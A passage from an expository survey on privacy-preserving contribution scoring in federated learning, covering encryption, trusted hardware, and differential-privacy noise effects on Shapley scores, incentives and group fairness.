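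Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) uses it to score clients when both the models and the test data are private. Multiplying encrypted numbers together takes a great deal of computation, so the paper's faster method avoids such multiplications between models and test data, and skips some test cases. Combining encryption with robust aggregation is harder still, and *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the computation required as prohibitive.

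Trusted hardware runs the calculation in a sealed part of a processor that the server's operator can't read. This avoids most of the overhead of encryption, but a flaw in the chip could expose every client's update at once. *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2021) moves the scoring to a blockchain to address a separate concern, that the server might not score clients honestly. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object that this would require a drastic change to the system's architecture.

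### When privacy noise drowns out the score

Even if the calculation is hidden, the score itself can give something away. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, point out that an unusually large score can reveal that a record was in the training data or that it is rare. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. It requires that

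$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

for any set of possible results $O$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. Here $M$ is the noisy calculation and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy and requires more noise.

To protect a whole client, the guarantee must hold when $D$ and $D'$ differ by all of that client's records. Removing the client must then barely affect what anyone sees, but a leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing a client. In the earlier example, A scored 3 and C scored 1. If each published score had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2, C would appear ahead of A about 24% of the time.

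Fu and colleagues changed one label in a set of handwritten digits and recalculated every record's Shapley value. With the usual method of sampling orders, the largest change was 4.6 times the size of the average score. The noise has to be large enough to hide that change, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the standard Laplace method would add noise with a standard deviation of at least 6.5 times the average score, even if the server published only one score.

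Another approach is to add the noise during training and calculate the scores from the resulting models. Fu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and compared the 100 most influential training images with those from a model trained without noise. When influence was measured with a method called TracIn, the two lists shared 52% of their images at $\varepsilon = 68$, which is very weak privacy, and 47% at $\varepsilon = 4$. Since the overlap hardly fell as privacy became stronger, some of the disagreement may come from ordinary randomness in training. The noisy scores were nearly as good as noise-free scores at finding mislabelled images, so noise may do less harm when the scores are used only to catch bad data than when they are used to rank good clients.

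Noise also affects incentives if clients choose their own level of privacy. In *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), a participant that accepted weaker privacy got a higher Shapley value, while other participants' values fell. If the analysis ignored the noise, the participant could instead be penalised for that choice. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that noise can also protect attackers, because adding it before aggregation makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart.

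### Unequal effects on groups

Private training usually limits the length of each record's gradient before adding noise. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 4 is cut to length 1. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows that groups with larger gradients lose more from this limit, so the model learns their features less well. A small group may also have too few records to stand out from the noise.

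Poor tuning can exaggerate these effects. When Tory and colleagues trained their network-attack detector at $\varepsilon = 1$ with the learning rate they had used without noise, its F1 score was 0.007. Adjusting the learning rate raised the score to 0.738, compared with 0.954 without noise. The tuned model still detected only 52.5% of shellcode attacks, a rare type with 80 test cases. This result for attack types may not carry over to groups of people.

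*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites studies that found unequal effects, and a 2023 study that found these effects can be avoided if the settings are chosen for private training. There is little evidence from medicine, where *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found only a few studies that measured fairness at several levels of privacy.

Noise can also make the fairness scores unreliable. In Badar and colleagues' TrustFed, each client adds noise to its parity gap before reporting it. If a hospital's test patients include ten women and many more men, one changed prediction can move the gap by 0.10, and the Laplace method at $\varepsilon = 1$ would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 1,000 women and at least as many men, the standard deviation would be only 0.0014. The noise is therefore largest at the hospitals with the fewest patients from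 one of the groups, where the gap was already hardest to measure.
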